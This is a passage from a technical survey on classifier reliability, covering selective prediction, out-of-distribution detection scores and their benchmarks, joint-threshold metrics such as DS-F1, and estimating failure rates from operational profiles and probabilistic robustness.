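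Recalibration that only stretches or compresses the confidence scale does not change the order of the answers, so it does not change the gap. Temperature scaling can reverse the order of two answers when there are more than two classes, but it rarely does. For example, an image with scores of −2, −3 and −3 has a confidence of 0.58, and one with scores of 0, −0.1 and −3 has a confidence of 0.51. Dividing all the scores by 3 changes these confidences to 0.41 and 0.43, which reverses their order. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but hardly changed the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because the average can move individual answers up or down the ranking. The gap was wider for more severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images and for Camelyon17 images from a new hospital.

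Rabanser and Papernot also tested two sizes of Google's language model Gemma 3 on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge and MMLU. They report the area of the gap over all levels of coverage, called excess AURC, which is AURC minus the lowest value possible at accuracy $a$. For comparison, the table also lists $a \ln(1/a)$, which the area would be if the answers were in random order.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Area of the gap | Area for a random order | Ratio |
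|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 0.35 |
| 12 billion parameters, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 0.35 |
| 4 billion parameters, MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 0.35 |
| 12 billion parameters, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 0.37 |

They correctly conclude that a larger model has a smaller gap, but the ratios suggest that the gap is smaller because the model makes fewer errors. Measured relative to a random order, the larger model's confidence is no better than the smaller model's at picking out the errors that remain.

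They also compared the easiest and noisiest quarters of the MMLU questions, judged by how much people and models agreed on the answers. For the smaller model, the area was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. A random order cannot produce an area above 0.368, so confidence was almost useless on the noisy questions. The area for the easy questions may be low partly because there were few errors to rank.

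### Detecting confident errors

Classifiers make some errors with such high confidence that no practical threshold would stop them. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, argue that the softmax probability does not reveal some of these errors because it discards most of what the network computed. Just before its last layer, a typical Vision Transformer describes each image with 768 numbers, called features. Many changes to these features barely affect the largest probability, even if they make the features very unlike those of the predicted class's training examples.

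Their method, CANARY, measures this unusualness without retraining the network. It first finds the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and removes them. Those directions mostly separate the classes, which the probability already reflects. In what remains, the program measures the distance from the new image to its 100th-nearest neighbour among training images of the predicted class. It then converts both this distance and the ordinary confidence into percentiles among correctly classified validation images, $s_r$ and $s_m$, and combines them:

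$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$$

Higher values mean the answer is more likely to be right. Shin and Kim chose the weight $w$ using only familiar images. The weight ranged from 0.95 for networks whose confidence already ranked errors well to 0.70 for the weakest.

They tested five networks on 77 shifted datasets each, consisting of the 75 ImageNet-C sets, a set of difficult natural photographs and the renditions in ImageNet-R. Excess AURC matched or improved on that of confidence alone in 382 of the 385 combinations of network and dataset. AUROC fell by at most 0.0002. The table gives averages for three of the networks, with AUGRC expressed as undetected errors per 1,000 images.

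| Network | AUROC, confidence alone | AUROC, CANARY | Undetected errors, confidence alone | Undetected errors, CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.854 | 0.855 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.853 | 0.858 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.832 | 0.841 | 155.3 | 153.3 |

The improvement is consistent but small. Even for EfficientNet-B4, CANARY catches only about two more errors per 1,000 images, averaged over all levels of coverage, and leaves 153 undetected. More of the benefit seems to come at high confidence, as intended. For the same network, the chance of ranking a wrong answer above a right one fell by about 5%, while excess AURC, which gives more weight to confident errors, fell by 11%.

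Shin and Kim also found that CANARY helps most where ordinary confidence is worst at separating errors from correct predictions. Two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training had AUROCs of 0.878 and 0.865 on familiar images. CANARY raised the first version's AUROC under shift by 0.08 percentage points and the second's by 0.42. A developer can therefore use familiar images to estimate whether CANARY is worth adding.

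Unusual features alone were a poor guide to errors. Several of the 19 other methods in the comparison came from research on inputs from unknown classes, and most of these ranked errors less well than plain confidence. One that measures distance from the training classes had an AUROC of 0.42 on ViT-B/16, which is worse than guessing. CANARY avoids such failures by giving most of the weight to confidence, but it cannot detect an error if the image looks typical of the wrong class. If a photograph of a husky has the same features as the wolves in the training data, the classifier's confidence in "wolf" will be high and the distance from the wolf class will be small.

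## Can a classifier recognise inputs unlike its training data?

The methods in the previous section are mostly for finding errors on known classes, but none of the available labels is right for the batteries in the recycling plant. To avoid labelling them, the classifier needs a score that is high for glass, metal, paper and plastic and low for batteries, even though its training data contained none.

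### Scores for familiarity

The simplest choice is the usual confidence score, the maximum softmax probability:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k\, p_k$$

It works if an unknown-class input leaves the network unsure which label to give.

Softmax discards the overall level of the class scores, so 4, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as −1, −3 and −4. The energy score keeps this information:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \ln \sum_{k} e^{z_k}$$

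The log-sum-exp of the class scores, $\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, is 4.17 for the higher set of scores and −0.83 for the lower one. Energy is the negative of this quantity, so low energy means a familiar input. If unknown-class inputs tend to get low scores for every class, energy can separate them from familiar inputs where the softmax probability cannot. The maximum logit, $\max_k z_k$, can work for the same reason.

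Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features, $e(x)$. The program averages the features of each class's training images to get a centre $\mu_c$, and estimates a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest centre:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\; (e(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (e(x)-\mu_c)$$

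The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales each departure relative to the normal variation. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An image that differs from the nearest centre by 3 on the first and by 10 on the second has a squared distance of $3^2/1^2 + 10^2/10^2 = 10$. The first feature contributes nine tenths of this, even though the image differs less on it.

### How researchers grade the scores

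Researchers test a familiarity score on a mix of images from known and unknown classes. AUROC is the chance that a random known-class image scores higher than a random unknown-class image. It summarises all possible thresholds, so it doesn't show how the detector performs at any particular one.

The false positive rate at 95%, or FPR@95, is the share of unknown-class images that a detector accepts at the single threshold where it accepts 95% of known-class images. At this threshold, the detector in the recycling plant would send 500 of the 10,000 ordinary items to the human sorter each day. If its FPR@95 were 60%, it would accept 30 of the 50 batteries, and the sorter would find only 20 batteries among 520 items.

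OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, divides unknown classes into near and far. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, the near sets are CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which also show everyday objects and animals. The far sets are handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures and photographs of places. For ImageNet, the near sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far sets are iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals), textures and OpenImage-O.

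Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested 17 scores on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.808 for near classes and 0.793 for far ones. The best of the other scores reached 0.812 and 0.815, so years of research had added little for this network. Even with an AUROC of 0.808, the FPR@95 for near classes was 54%, which is high for practical use. "Far" describes how different the images look to people, and this network did not detect far classes more easily than near ones. A much larger network fine-tuned on ImageNet did, with an AUROC of 0.817 for near classes and 0.906 for far ones.

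### Do these scores measure the right thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better formulas will not solve the problem. A detector is supposed to determine whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Mahalanobis distance measures whether the input's features are atypical, and the softmax probability indicates whether the network is uncertain which known label to choose. Neither necessarily shows whether the source is different, because training a network only to tell known classes apart does not require it to learn what distinguishes them from everything else.

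A ResNet-18 trained on only three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) classified them with 95% accuracy. But when it was shown dogs, an unknown class, Mahalanobis distance detected them barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.537. The features of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats, presumably because anything that separates a cat from a truck also separates a dog from a truck. In a similar experiment, a small network trained on automobiles and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

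Three classes are an extreme case, since a network that must tell 1,000 classes apart has to learn many more features. Li, Lu and colleagues therefore tested how well the features of larger networks can separate known from unknown classes. For each combination of four ImageNet-trained networks and three sets of unknown-class images, they trained a linear classifier, the oracle, on the features of images labelled as known-class or unknown-class. They then tested it on other images from the same two sources. A real detector never gets such labels, so if even the oracle cannot separate the two groups, the features probably lack the information needed to do so.

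The oracle made errors with every network on ImageNet-OOD, which consists of classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000. Li, Lu and colleagues call the gap between its AUROC and 1 irreducible error. This error was still over 5 percentage points for the largest network they tried, which was trained on images collected from across the internet. "Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because a linear oracle can't draw curved boundaries as Mahalanobis distance can. But the best of six detection scores was consistently worse than the oracle, so the features contained useful information that the scores did not use.

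A second experiment suggests this is because most of a network's hundreds of feature directions are irrelevant to any given unknown class and only add noise to the distance. Li, Lu and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, on known-class and unknown-class images together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best result, and recalculated the Mahalanobis distance. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two Vision Transformers, this closed almost the whole gap to the oracle.

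A developer cannot use this method because it requires images from the unknown classes in advance. The selected directions also did not generalise to other unknown classes. The 32 directions that helped one Vision Transformer detect ImageNet-OOD images made it considerably worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist images.

Scores based on class probabilities fail in two ways. First, an ambiguous image from a known class can get low confidence, as when a photograph shows objects from several ImageNet classes. When Li, Lu and colleagues used only such photographs as the known-class images, AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was about 0.6. Second, an image that belongs to no known class can get high confidence. On pictures of striped textures, all the scores the team tried did about as well as guessing. Across 14 networks and three sets of unknown classes, the softmax probability had an average FPR@95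 of 66.5%.

### Can training on unfamiliar inputs fix the problem?

One proposed remedy, outlier exposure, adds images of unknown classes to the training data and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them. In Li, Lu and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, this improved the detection of most unknown classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the added images. Outlier exposure also cut accuracy on shifted inputs by more than 10%. A network trained to have low confidence on many unusual images will also have low confidence on unusual images of the classes it was trained to recognise.

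Another remedy is to add an extra class for "anything else". Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network reliably assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

Another approach measures uncertainty about the network's parameters, for example by training several copies and comparing their predictions. This uncertainty shrinks as the training data grow, even though adding photographs of cats and trucks doesn't reduce the number of other things the network could encounter. In an experiment with three known classes, detection of unfamiliar inputs became worse as the researchers added training data.

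Another approach is to model the known inputs and flag any input to which the model assigns low probability. Li, Lu and colleagues show with a simple example that a better model can be a worse detector. Suppose each input is a single number. Known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unknown inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A perfect model of the known inputs flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model that wrongly places the known inputs far below 0 flags the largest numbers, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. It does better only because the unknown inputs happen to be larger on average. If their mean were −2, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.08.

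In this example, the right detector depends on where the unknown inputs are. Bayes' rule shows that the same is true in general:

$$P(\text{unknown} \mid x) \;\propto\; \frac{p(x \mid \text{unknown})}{p(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the distribution of known inputs, and the numerator describes inputs that nobody has collected yet. Li, Lu and colleagues conclude that researchers should develop methods to estimate this probability directly. But such methods would also have to make assumptions about the numerator, so they face the same difficulty as existing scores. Their argument shows that no score learned from known classes alone can work for every unknown class. It doesn't establish how well a score works for the unknown classes a particular user will meet, and an AUROC of 0.906 on OpenOOD's far sets is still useful.

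Broader training helps networks detect unknown classes. Among 54 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally better at this. The largest improvement came from networks first trained on ImageNet-21K, a bigger collection from which ImageNet-OOD's images come. Those networks had therefore already seen the "unknown" classes in training, and the classes were missing only from their final list of labels.

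### When the benchmark is at fault

A poor result can also come from a mistake in the test. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) investigated a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far worse than guessing. The detector switches off parts of a network, records how the features change, and applies Mahalanobis distance to those changes. The test treated memos as the unknown class, but the network had trained on memos, and the detector's reference set of familiar documents also included them. The detector correctly gave memos high familiarity scores, which the benchmark counted as failure.

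Balachandran then retrained the network without memos and removed them from the detector's reference set. AUROC for memos rose to 0.911.

| | Memos in training and reference data | Memos removed from both |
|---|---|---|
| The investigated detector | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Ordinary Mahalanobis distance | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.634 | 0.924 |
| Linear classifier trained with labels | 1.000 | 0.985 |

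The oracle in the last row, which is like the one above, suggests a way to spot the mistake without retraining. A class that the network learned in training is easy to separate with labels, but an ordinary detector treats it as familiar. Balachandran therefore flags a benchmark if the oracle's AUROC is at least 0.95 and the best ordinary detector's is below 0.65. The rule caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases.

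Leaks of this kind do not seem to explain the poor results on standard image benchmarks. Of 24 common pairings of a network with unknown-class data, the rule flagged only one, a CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10. Balachandran considers this a false alarm, because CIFAR-10's broad categories overlap with CIFAR-100's narrower ones and are hard to tell apart from them.

A more common problem is that test images contain known objects. Balachandran cites 2023 work by Bitterwolf and colleagues, who found that more than half of the images in some popular unknown-class test sets for ImageNet contained objects from known classes. A detector that accepts such an image is arguably right, but the test counts that as a false positive. Bitterwolf and colleagues created NINCO, one of OpenOOD's near sets, by checking images by hand.

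With the leak removed, Balachandran still found a gap like the one in the oracle test. The gap was 0.001 for a CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers, between 0.02 and 0.10 for most near classes, and 0.29 in the hardest case. In one setting, however, ordinary Mahalanobis distance scored 0.940 and the oracle only 0.918, so this oracle is not a strict upper limit either. Mahalanobis distance could score higher because it used the original features, while the oracle used the recorded changes.

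### Should a detector look for unfamiliar inputs or for errors?

Users might not mind that a score measures something other than unfamiliarity, as long as it catches the inputs that the classifier would get wrong. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue that scores should be judged by whether they catch these errors. They point out that many papers present detecting unfamiliar inputs as a way to prevent classification errors, but then test whether the detector can tell one dataset from another.

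A classifier that distinguishes apes from bears may correctly label an ape species missing from its training data but mislabel a blurred photograph of a familiar ape. A test in which a detector should flag only unfamiliar inputs would count flagging the new species as correct and flagging the blurred photograph as an error.

This reply answers part of the later critique. If a network is unsure about a cluttered photograph and likely to mislabel it, a low score is useful even though the photograph comes from the usual source. But the reply does not apply to the dogs. The classifier can only answer airplane, cat or truck, so it mislabels every dog. For unknown classes like this, detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting errors are the same task, and an AUROC of 0.537 means the score fails at it.

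Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark, FD-Shifts, to compare how well different scores detect errors. It covers ordinary test images, corrupted images, unfamiliar kinds of known classes, and unknown classes. They grade each score by AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve from the previous section. The table gives results for Vision Transformers trained on CIFAR-100, with AURC multiplied by 1,000. Lower values are better.

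| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| Unfamiliar kinds of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| Unknown classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| Unknown classes from TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

Mahalanobis distance does better on two of the three unknown-class sets and worse everywhere else. The rest of the study, which compared scores from four research communities, showed a similar pattern. None of the specialised scores beat the softmax baselines across all the tests, although several did better on unknown classes that looked very different from the training images.

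Without a rounding error, the softmax probability might do even better in other studies. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, a very confident network's largest probability often rounds to exactly 1, so that many answers get the same score. This rounding affected 82% of the CIFAR-10 results for Jaeger and colleagues' Vision Transformer. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic, without changing the network, raised the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers from 0.86 to 0.95.

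FD-Shifts still tests two kinds of error separately. In its unknown-class tests, Jaeger and colleagues leave out the known-class images that the classifier gets wrong, so that the result reflects only how well a score handles the new classes. A real system receives misclassified known-class images and new-class images together, and has to handle both with the same rule.

### One measure for five kinds of input

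Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, applies the same rule to every kind of input. The classifier answers if its maximum softmax probability reaches a threshold, which is set so that it answers 95% of the clean images it classifies correctly. The detection accuracy rate is the share of inputs that the classifier either answers correctly or declines when its answer would have been wrong.

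The test data consist of clean images, corrupted images, images altered by AutoAttack, images from unknown classes, and unrecognisable images such as random blobs or photographs with scrambled pixels. The table gives the detection accuracy rate in percent for three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The PixMix training method mixes photographs with pictures of patterns.

| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked | Unknown classes | Unrecognisable | Mean |
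|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.2 | 80.9 | 3.6 | 74.6 | 62.6 | 63.0 |
| Adversarial | 85.5 | 80.3 | 68.6 | 49.8 | 13.3 | 59.5 |
| PixMix | 92.9 | 85.4 | 5.6 | 88.0 | 99.7 | 74.3 |

Adversarial training made the network much more robust to attacks but much worse at recognising unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-100, the adversarially trained network was usually more confident about random noise than about real test images, with an AUROC of 0.16. Ranking networks by robust accuracy would not reveal this weakness, and might even favour networks that have it.

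PixMix has the highest mean, but it handles only 5.6% of attacked images well, so the mean is a poor guide for anyone who expects attacks. Some of its success with unknown classes may come from the test data, which include textures that may resemble the patterns used in training. Its AUROC was 7 points higher than that of ordinary training on textures, but less than 3 points higher on each of the other two unknown-class sets.

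The results for attacked images also need care because AutoAttack is designed to change the label, whether or not the network is confident in the wrong answer. The adversarially trained network classified 49% of images correctly under the $\ell_\infty$ attack and 59% under the $\ell_2$ attack, so much of its 68.6% comes from declining to answer. That figure would probably fall if an attacker knew about the threshold and looked for confident wrong answers.

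Spratling concludes that standard measures grossly overestimate how well networks reject unknown classes in practice, since AUROC for the ordinary network was between 0.89 and 0.96 on the same unknown-class sets. AUROC is not the share of unknown-class images detected, so the comparison is not quite fair. But the results do depend heavily on the threshold. When the classifier had to answer 99% of the clean images it got right, the ordinary network's rate for unknown classes fell from 74.6% to 39.0%. It also lost its lead over the adversarially trained network in the mean, with both at 48.1%.

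### Two scores and two thresholds

The FD-Shifts results suggest that one score may not be enough, since the softmax probability is better at finding errors on known classes and feature distances are sometimes better at finding unknown ones. Li, Sha and colleagues therefore evaluate systems that use both. The system accepts an input only if its familiarity score reaches one threshold, $\tau_{\text{OOD}}$, and its confidence score reaches another, $\tau_{\text{ID}}$. They define three counts:

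- A true accept (TA) is a known-class input that the system accepts and labels correctly.
- A false accept (FA) is an accepted input with a wrong label, which includes every accepted input from an unknown class.
- A false reject (FR) is any known-class input that does not end up as a true accept.

Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are true accepts, and recall is the share of known-class inputs that are true accepts. The F1 score combines the two, and DS-F1 (DS stands for "double scoring") is the best F1 score that any pair of thresholds can achieve:

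$$\text{DS-F1} = \max_{\tau_{\text{OOD}},\,\tau_{\text{ID}}} \frac{2\,\mathrm{TA}}{2\,\mathrm{TA} + \mathrm{FA} + \mathrm{FR}}$$

Suppose a test contains 100 known-class images, 80 of which the classifier labels correctly, and 40 unknown-class images.

| Rule | Known, right, accepted (TA) | Known, wrong, accepted | Unknown, accepted | FA | FR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 80 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 0.67 |
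| Confidence threshold only | 75 | 8 | 25 | 33 | 25 | 0.72 |
| Both thresholds | 73 | 7 | 10 | 17 | 27 | 0.77 |

Adding the familiarity threshold removes two correct answers and 15 unknown-class images, so F1 rises. Of the 27 false rejects in the last row, 7 are correct answers that the system declined and 20 are images that the classifier got wrong. The system rightly declined 13 of those 20, so the name "false reject" is misleading. The definition also means that recall can never exceed the classifier's accuracy, so DS-F1 reflects both that accuracy and how well the system detects unknown classes.

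DS-AURC extends the area under the risk-coverage curve in the same way. Coverage $u$ is the share of known-class inputs that the system accepts, and risk is the share of all accepted inputs that are false accepts. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, and DS-AURC uses the one with the lowest risk:

$$\text{DS-AURC} = \int_0^1 \min\{\,\mathrm{risk}(\tau_{\text{OOD}}, \tau_{\text{ID}}) : \mathrm{coverage} = u\,\}\; du$$

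Li, Sha and colleagues illustrate the need for a joint measure with two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100. One used the standard cross-entropy loss, and the other used CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate and better at detecting handwritten digits as unlike its training data, but its confidence separated right from wrong answers on CIFAR-100 less well. The cross-entropy network scored better on both DS-F1 and DS-AURC.

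That conclusion depends on the familiarity score. The example uses KLM, which compares the predicted probabilities with a typical pattern for each class. CutMix did better than cross-entropy on the full collection of far classes when the score was distance to the nearest training images, with a DS-F1 of 0.598 against 0.583 and a DS-AURC, where lower is better, of 0.312 against 0.335. CutMix's disadvantage on known classes is also uncertain, because its AURC of 0.069 was above cross-entropy's 0.062 by only one standard deviation (0.007 over three training runs).

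### Near and far unknown classes

The next table shows how much a familiarity score adds to the maximum softmax probability. For each measure, the second figure comes from whichever of the 19 familiarity scores did best.

| Known classes | Unknown classes | DS-F1, softmax only | DS-F1, best addition | DS-AURC, softmax only | DS-AURC, best addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.202 | 0.196 |
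| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.570 | 0.592 | 0.368 | 0.313 |
| ImageNet | Near | 0.706 | 0.707 | 0.241 | 0.226 |
| ImageNet | Far | 0.791 | 0.796 | 0.098 | 0.077 |

A familiarity score lowered DS-AURC by 15% and 21% for far classes, but by only 3% and 6% for near ones. It raised DS-F1 only slightly, and hardly at all for near classes. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, since a developer would have to choose the familiarity score before seeing the results.

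Part of the consistent advantage of two scores over one, which Li, Sha and colleagues present as a finding, follows from the definition of a two-score system. Setting one of the two thresholds so low that it rejects nothing always leaves a system with one score. The best pair of thresholds therefore cannot do worse on the same data than the best single threshold for either score.

One of the paper's checks gives inconsistent results. For near classes on CIFAR-100, the paper reports a DS-F1 of 0.675 with softmax probability as the confidence score and ViM, which combines features with class scores, as the familiarity score. With the roles exchanged, it reports 0.473. The system accepts an input only if both scores are high enough, so exchanging the roles should change nothing. The 0.473 is also well below the 0.674 that softmax achieves alone. The search probably missed the best thresholds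 for ViM. If such errors are possible, differences of a few thousandths between familiarity scores are hard to trust.

Improving the classifier had a larger effect than adding a familiarity score. SURE+, a training recipe that Li, Sha and colleagues propose, raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. With softmax alone, DS-F1 rose from 0.674 to 0.707 for near classes and from 0.570 to 0.614 for far ones. Much of this gain may come from the higher accuracy, which raises the limit on recall.

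### Does choosing thresholds on the test data flatter the result?

DS-F1 uses the thresholds that work best on the test data, and nobody can know those thresholds beforehand. To see how much this matters, Li, Sha and colleagues chose thresholds for a CIFAR-100 network on a validation set with CIFAR-10 as the unknown classes, then applied them to a test set with MNIST digits as the unknown class. They used ReAct as the familiarity score, which limits unusually large feature values before the network computes its class scores.

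| Rule | F1 with validation thresholds | F1 with the best test thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 0.244 | 0.272 |
| Familiarity only | 0.249 | 0.303 |
| Both | 0.260 | 0.319 |

Choosing the thresholds on the test data instead of the validation data raised the combined system's score from 0.260 to 0.319. This increase is more than five times the system's lead over the familiarity score alone when both used validation thresholds. The three rules ranked in the same order either way, but this was not guaranteed, because two thresholds are certain to do at least as well as one only on the data used to choose them.

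Chance probably explains little of the difference, because a search over two thresholds can't easily overfit thousands of images. The change in unknown classes is a more likely cause. The best confidence threshold was 0.927 for CIFAR-10 but 0.371 for MNIST, where the system did better by relying mainly on familiarity. A developer who prepares for one kind of unknown input and meets another will see the same drop in performance, so the validation figure is the more realistic of the two.

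The low F1 values also reflect the mix of images. A system that accepted everything would have an F1 of 0.52 with an accuracy of 77% and equal numbers of known-class and unknown-class images. The best result here was 0.319, so the digits must have outnumbered the CIFAR-100 images by almost three to one or more. As the share of unknown-class inputs grows, precision falls even with the same detector, and the best thresholds change. Spratling's threshold depends only on known-class images, so it isn't tuned to particular unknown classes, but it also cannot adapt to how often unknown-class inputs arrive or how much harm they do.

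## How often will a classifier fail in its intended use?

The best thresholds for declining inputs depend on which inputs arrive and how often, and so does a classifier's overall error rate. Software engineers therefore define reliability relative to an operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs a program will meet in its intended use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, apply this idea to classifiers. Their measure is the probability of misclassification per input, or pmi:

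$$\lambda = \int \mathbf{1}\{f(x) \neq y(x)\}\; p_{\text{op}}(x)\, dx$$

Here $p_{\text{op}}$ is the operational profile and $y(x)$ is the correct label for input $x$. A pmi of 0.02 means a user can expect two errors per 100 inputs in the long run. The formula covers the batteries in the recycling plant if every label for a battery counts as an error.

Suppose a classifier makes errors on 1% of images taken by day and 20% of images taken at night. If 5% of its images are taken at night, its pmi is $0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 1.95\%$. If 40% are taken at night, as they might be in a northern winter, the same classifier's pmi is $0.6 \times 1\% + 0.4 \times 20\% = 8.6\%$, more than four times as high.

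Ordinary test error estimates the pmi if the test images come from the operational profile. It is harder to collect enough evidence to support a claim that failures are rare.

### How many tests does a low failure rate need?

Suppose an evaluator draws $n$ independent inputs from the profile and the classifier gets all of them right. A classifier with failure rate $p$ would manage this with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a limit $p_0$, the evaluator needs

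$$(1-p_0)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_0)} \approx \frac{3}{p_0}$$

For a limit of 1 in 10,000, this requires 29,956 tests without a failure. If the classifier fails once, the same claim requires about 47,400 tests, and if it fails five times, the claim requires about 105,000.

A classifier has a good chance of passing only if its failure rate is well below the limit. One that fails on 1 in 20,000 inputs, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 tests without a failure. One that fails on 1 in 100,000 has a 74% chance.

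Each test also needs a correct label, and if the developer retrains the classifier after a failure, the count of tests restarts from zero. A run of 30,000 consecutive camera frames cannot replace 30,000 independent tests, because neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), which extends the method of Zhao and colleagues, handles this by counting only the frame in which an object first comes into the camera's view.

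Sampling separately from inputs with high and low confidence can sometimes reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose a classifier is confident about 90% of its inputs and wrong on 0.1% of those, and is wrong on 10% of the rest. Its pmi is 1.09%. With 1,000 labels for randomly chosen inputs, the standard error of the estimate is 0.33 percentage points. If the evaluator instead labels 500 randomly chosen inputs from each group and weights the results by the groups' shares, the standard error falls to 0.18 points. Random sampling from all inputs would need about 3,150 labels to reach the same standard error.

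The same trick does not help to support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000. If no test fails, the results give no reason to think that the confident answers are safer than the others. Without such a reason, the best plan is to divide the tests between the groups in proportion to the profile, which again takes about 30,000 tests.

### Probabilistic and worst-case robustness

Zhao and colleagues look for additional evidence by testing the classifier on slightly altered copies of each labelled image. A slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so a program can test many copies without new labels.

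Whereas robust accuracy depends on the worst permitted alteration, probabilistic robustness, which Webb and colleagues proposed in 2019, depends on the share of random perturbations that cause an error:

$$\lambda(x, \varepsilon) = \mathbb{P}_{\delta}\big(f(x+\delta) \neq y\big), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The perturbation $\delta$ usually has a uniform distribution, so every permitted perturbation is equally likely. No attacker searches for one that makes the classifier fail, whereas in adversarial sparsity an attacker still controls part of the perturbation.

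The same network can look very different under the two kinds of robustness. Dong, Huang and colleagues tested an ordinary MNIST network on one digit with a perturbation limit of 0.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. They estimated that $5.85 \times 10^{-19}$ of the perturbations caused an error. At a billion random attempts per second, finding one would take about 54 years on average. Yet a formal verification program could not prove that no perturbation within the limit caused an error, so the network's worst-case robustness on that digit remained unknown. On one CIFAR-10 photograph with a limit of 0.1, the estimated share of perturbations that caused an error was 42% for an ordinary network and about $10^{-22}$ for an adversarially trained one.

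Plain random sampling would need too many samples to measure such small shares. The researchers instead used adaptive multilevel splitting, which works in stages. The program draws random perturbations and keeps the tenth that come closest to causing an error. It then samples only among perturbations at least that close, keeps the closest tenth of those, and repeats until some of the samples cause errors. Six stages reach a share of one in a million, because $0.1^6 = 10^{-6}$, and take thousands of samples instead of millions.

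Dong, Huang and colleagues prefer the probabilistic measure because every practical application tolerates some risk, and almost no network can resist all perturbations of all inputs. This is a good argument when the perturbations come from sensor noise, but a poor one when they come from an attacker, who can use the gradient to find errors that random noise would almost never cause.

### From local tests to a failure rate

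Zhao and colleagues combine these local tests with the operational profile. Their main example is a challenge from Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in the unit square and belongs to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. A network learns to distinguish the classes, and the task is to find an upper limit on the chance that it misclassifies the next point.

The first step is to divide the square into cells so small that all the points in a cell should have the same correct label. Zhao and colleagues measured a separation of 0.004013 between points of different classes in the data, so they chose cells 0.004 wide, 62,500 in all. For images, they rely on an earlier finding that, in the datasets studied, the separation $r$ between photographs of different classes was three to seven times the perturbation limits commonly used in robustness research.

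The second step estimates how often inputs will fall in each cell, which requires no labels. It uses kernel density estimation, which places a smooth hump over every observed point and adds the humps together. The height of the sum at the centre of cell $i$, multiplied by the cell's area, gives the cell's share of the profile, $q_i$.

The third step finds the error rate in each cell, $\lambda_i$, by testing the network on random points spread evenly across it. These points need a correct label, and where it comes from depends on the cell:

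- If the cell contains labelled data of one class, that class is the correct label.
- If it contains data of both classes, the method sets the cell's error rate to 100%, which is deliberately pessimistic.
- If it contains no data, the network classifies several random points in the cell, and its most common answer becomes the correct label.

The last step adds everything up, as in the example of day and night but with 62,500 conditions instead of two:

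$$\lambda = \sum_{i} q_i\, \lambda_i$$

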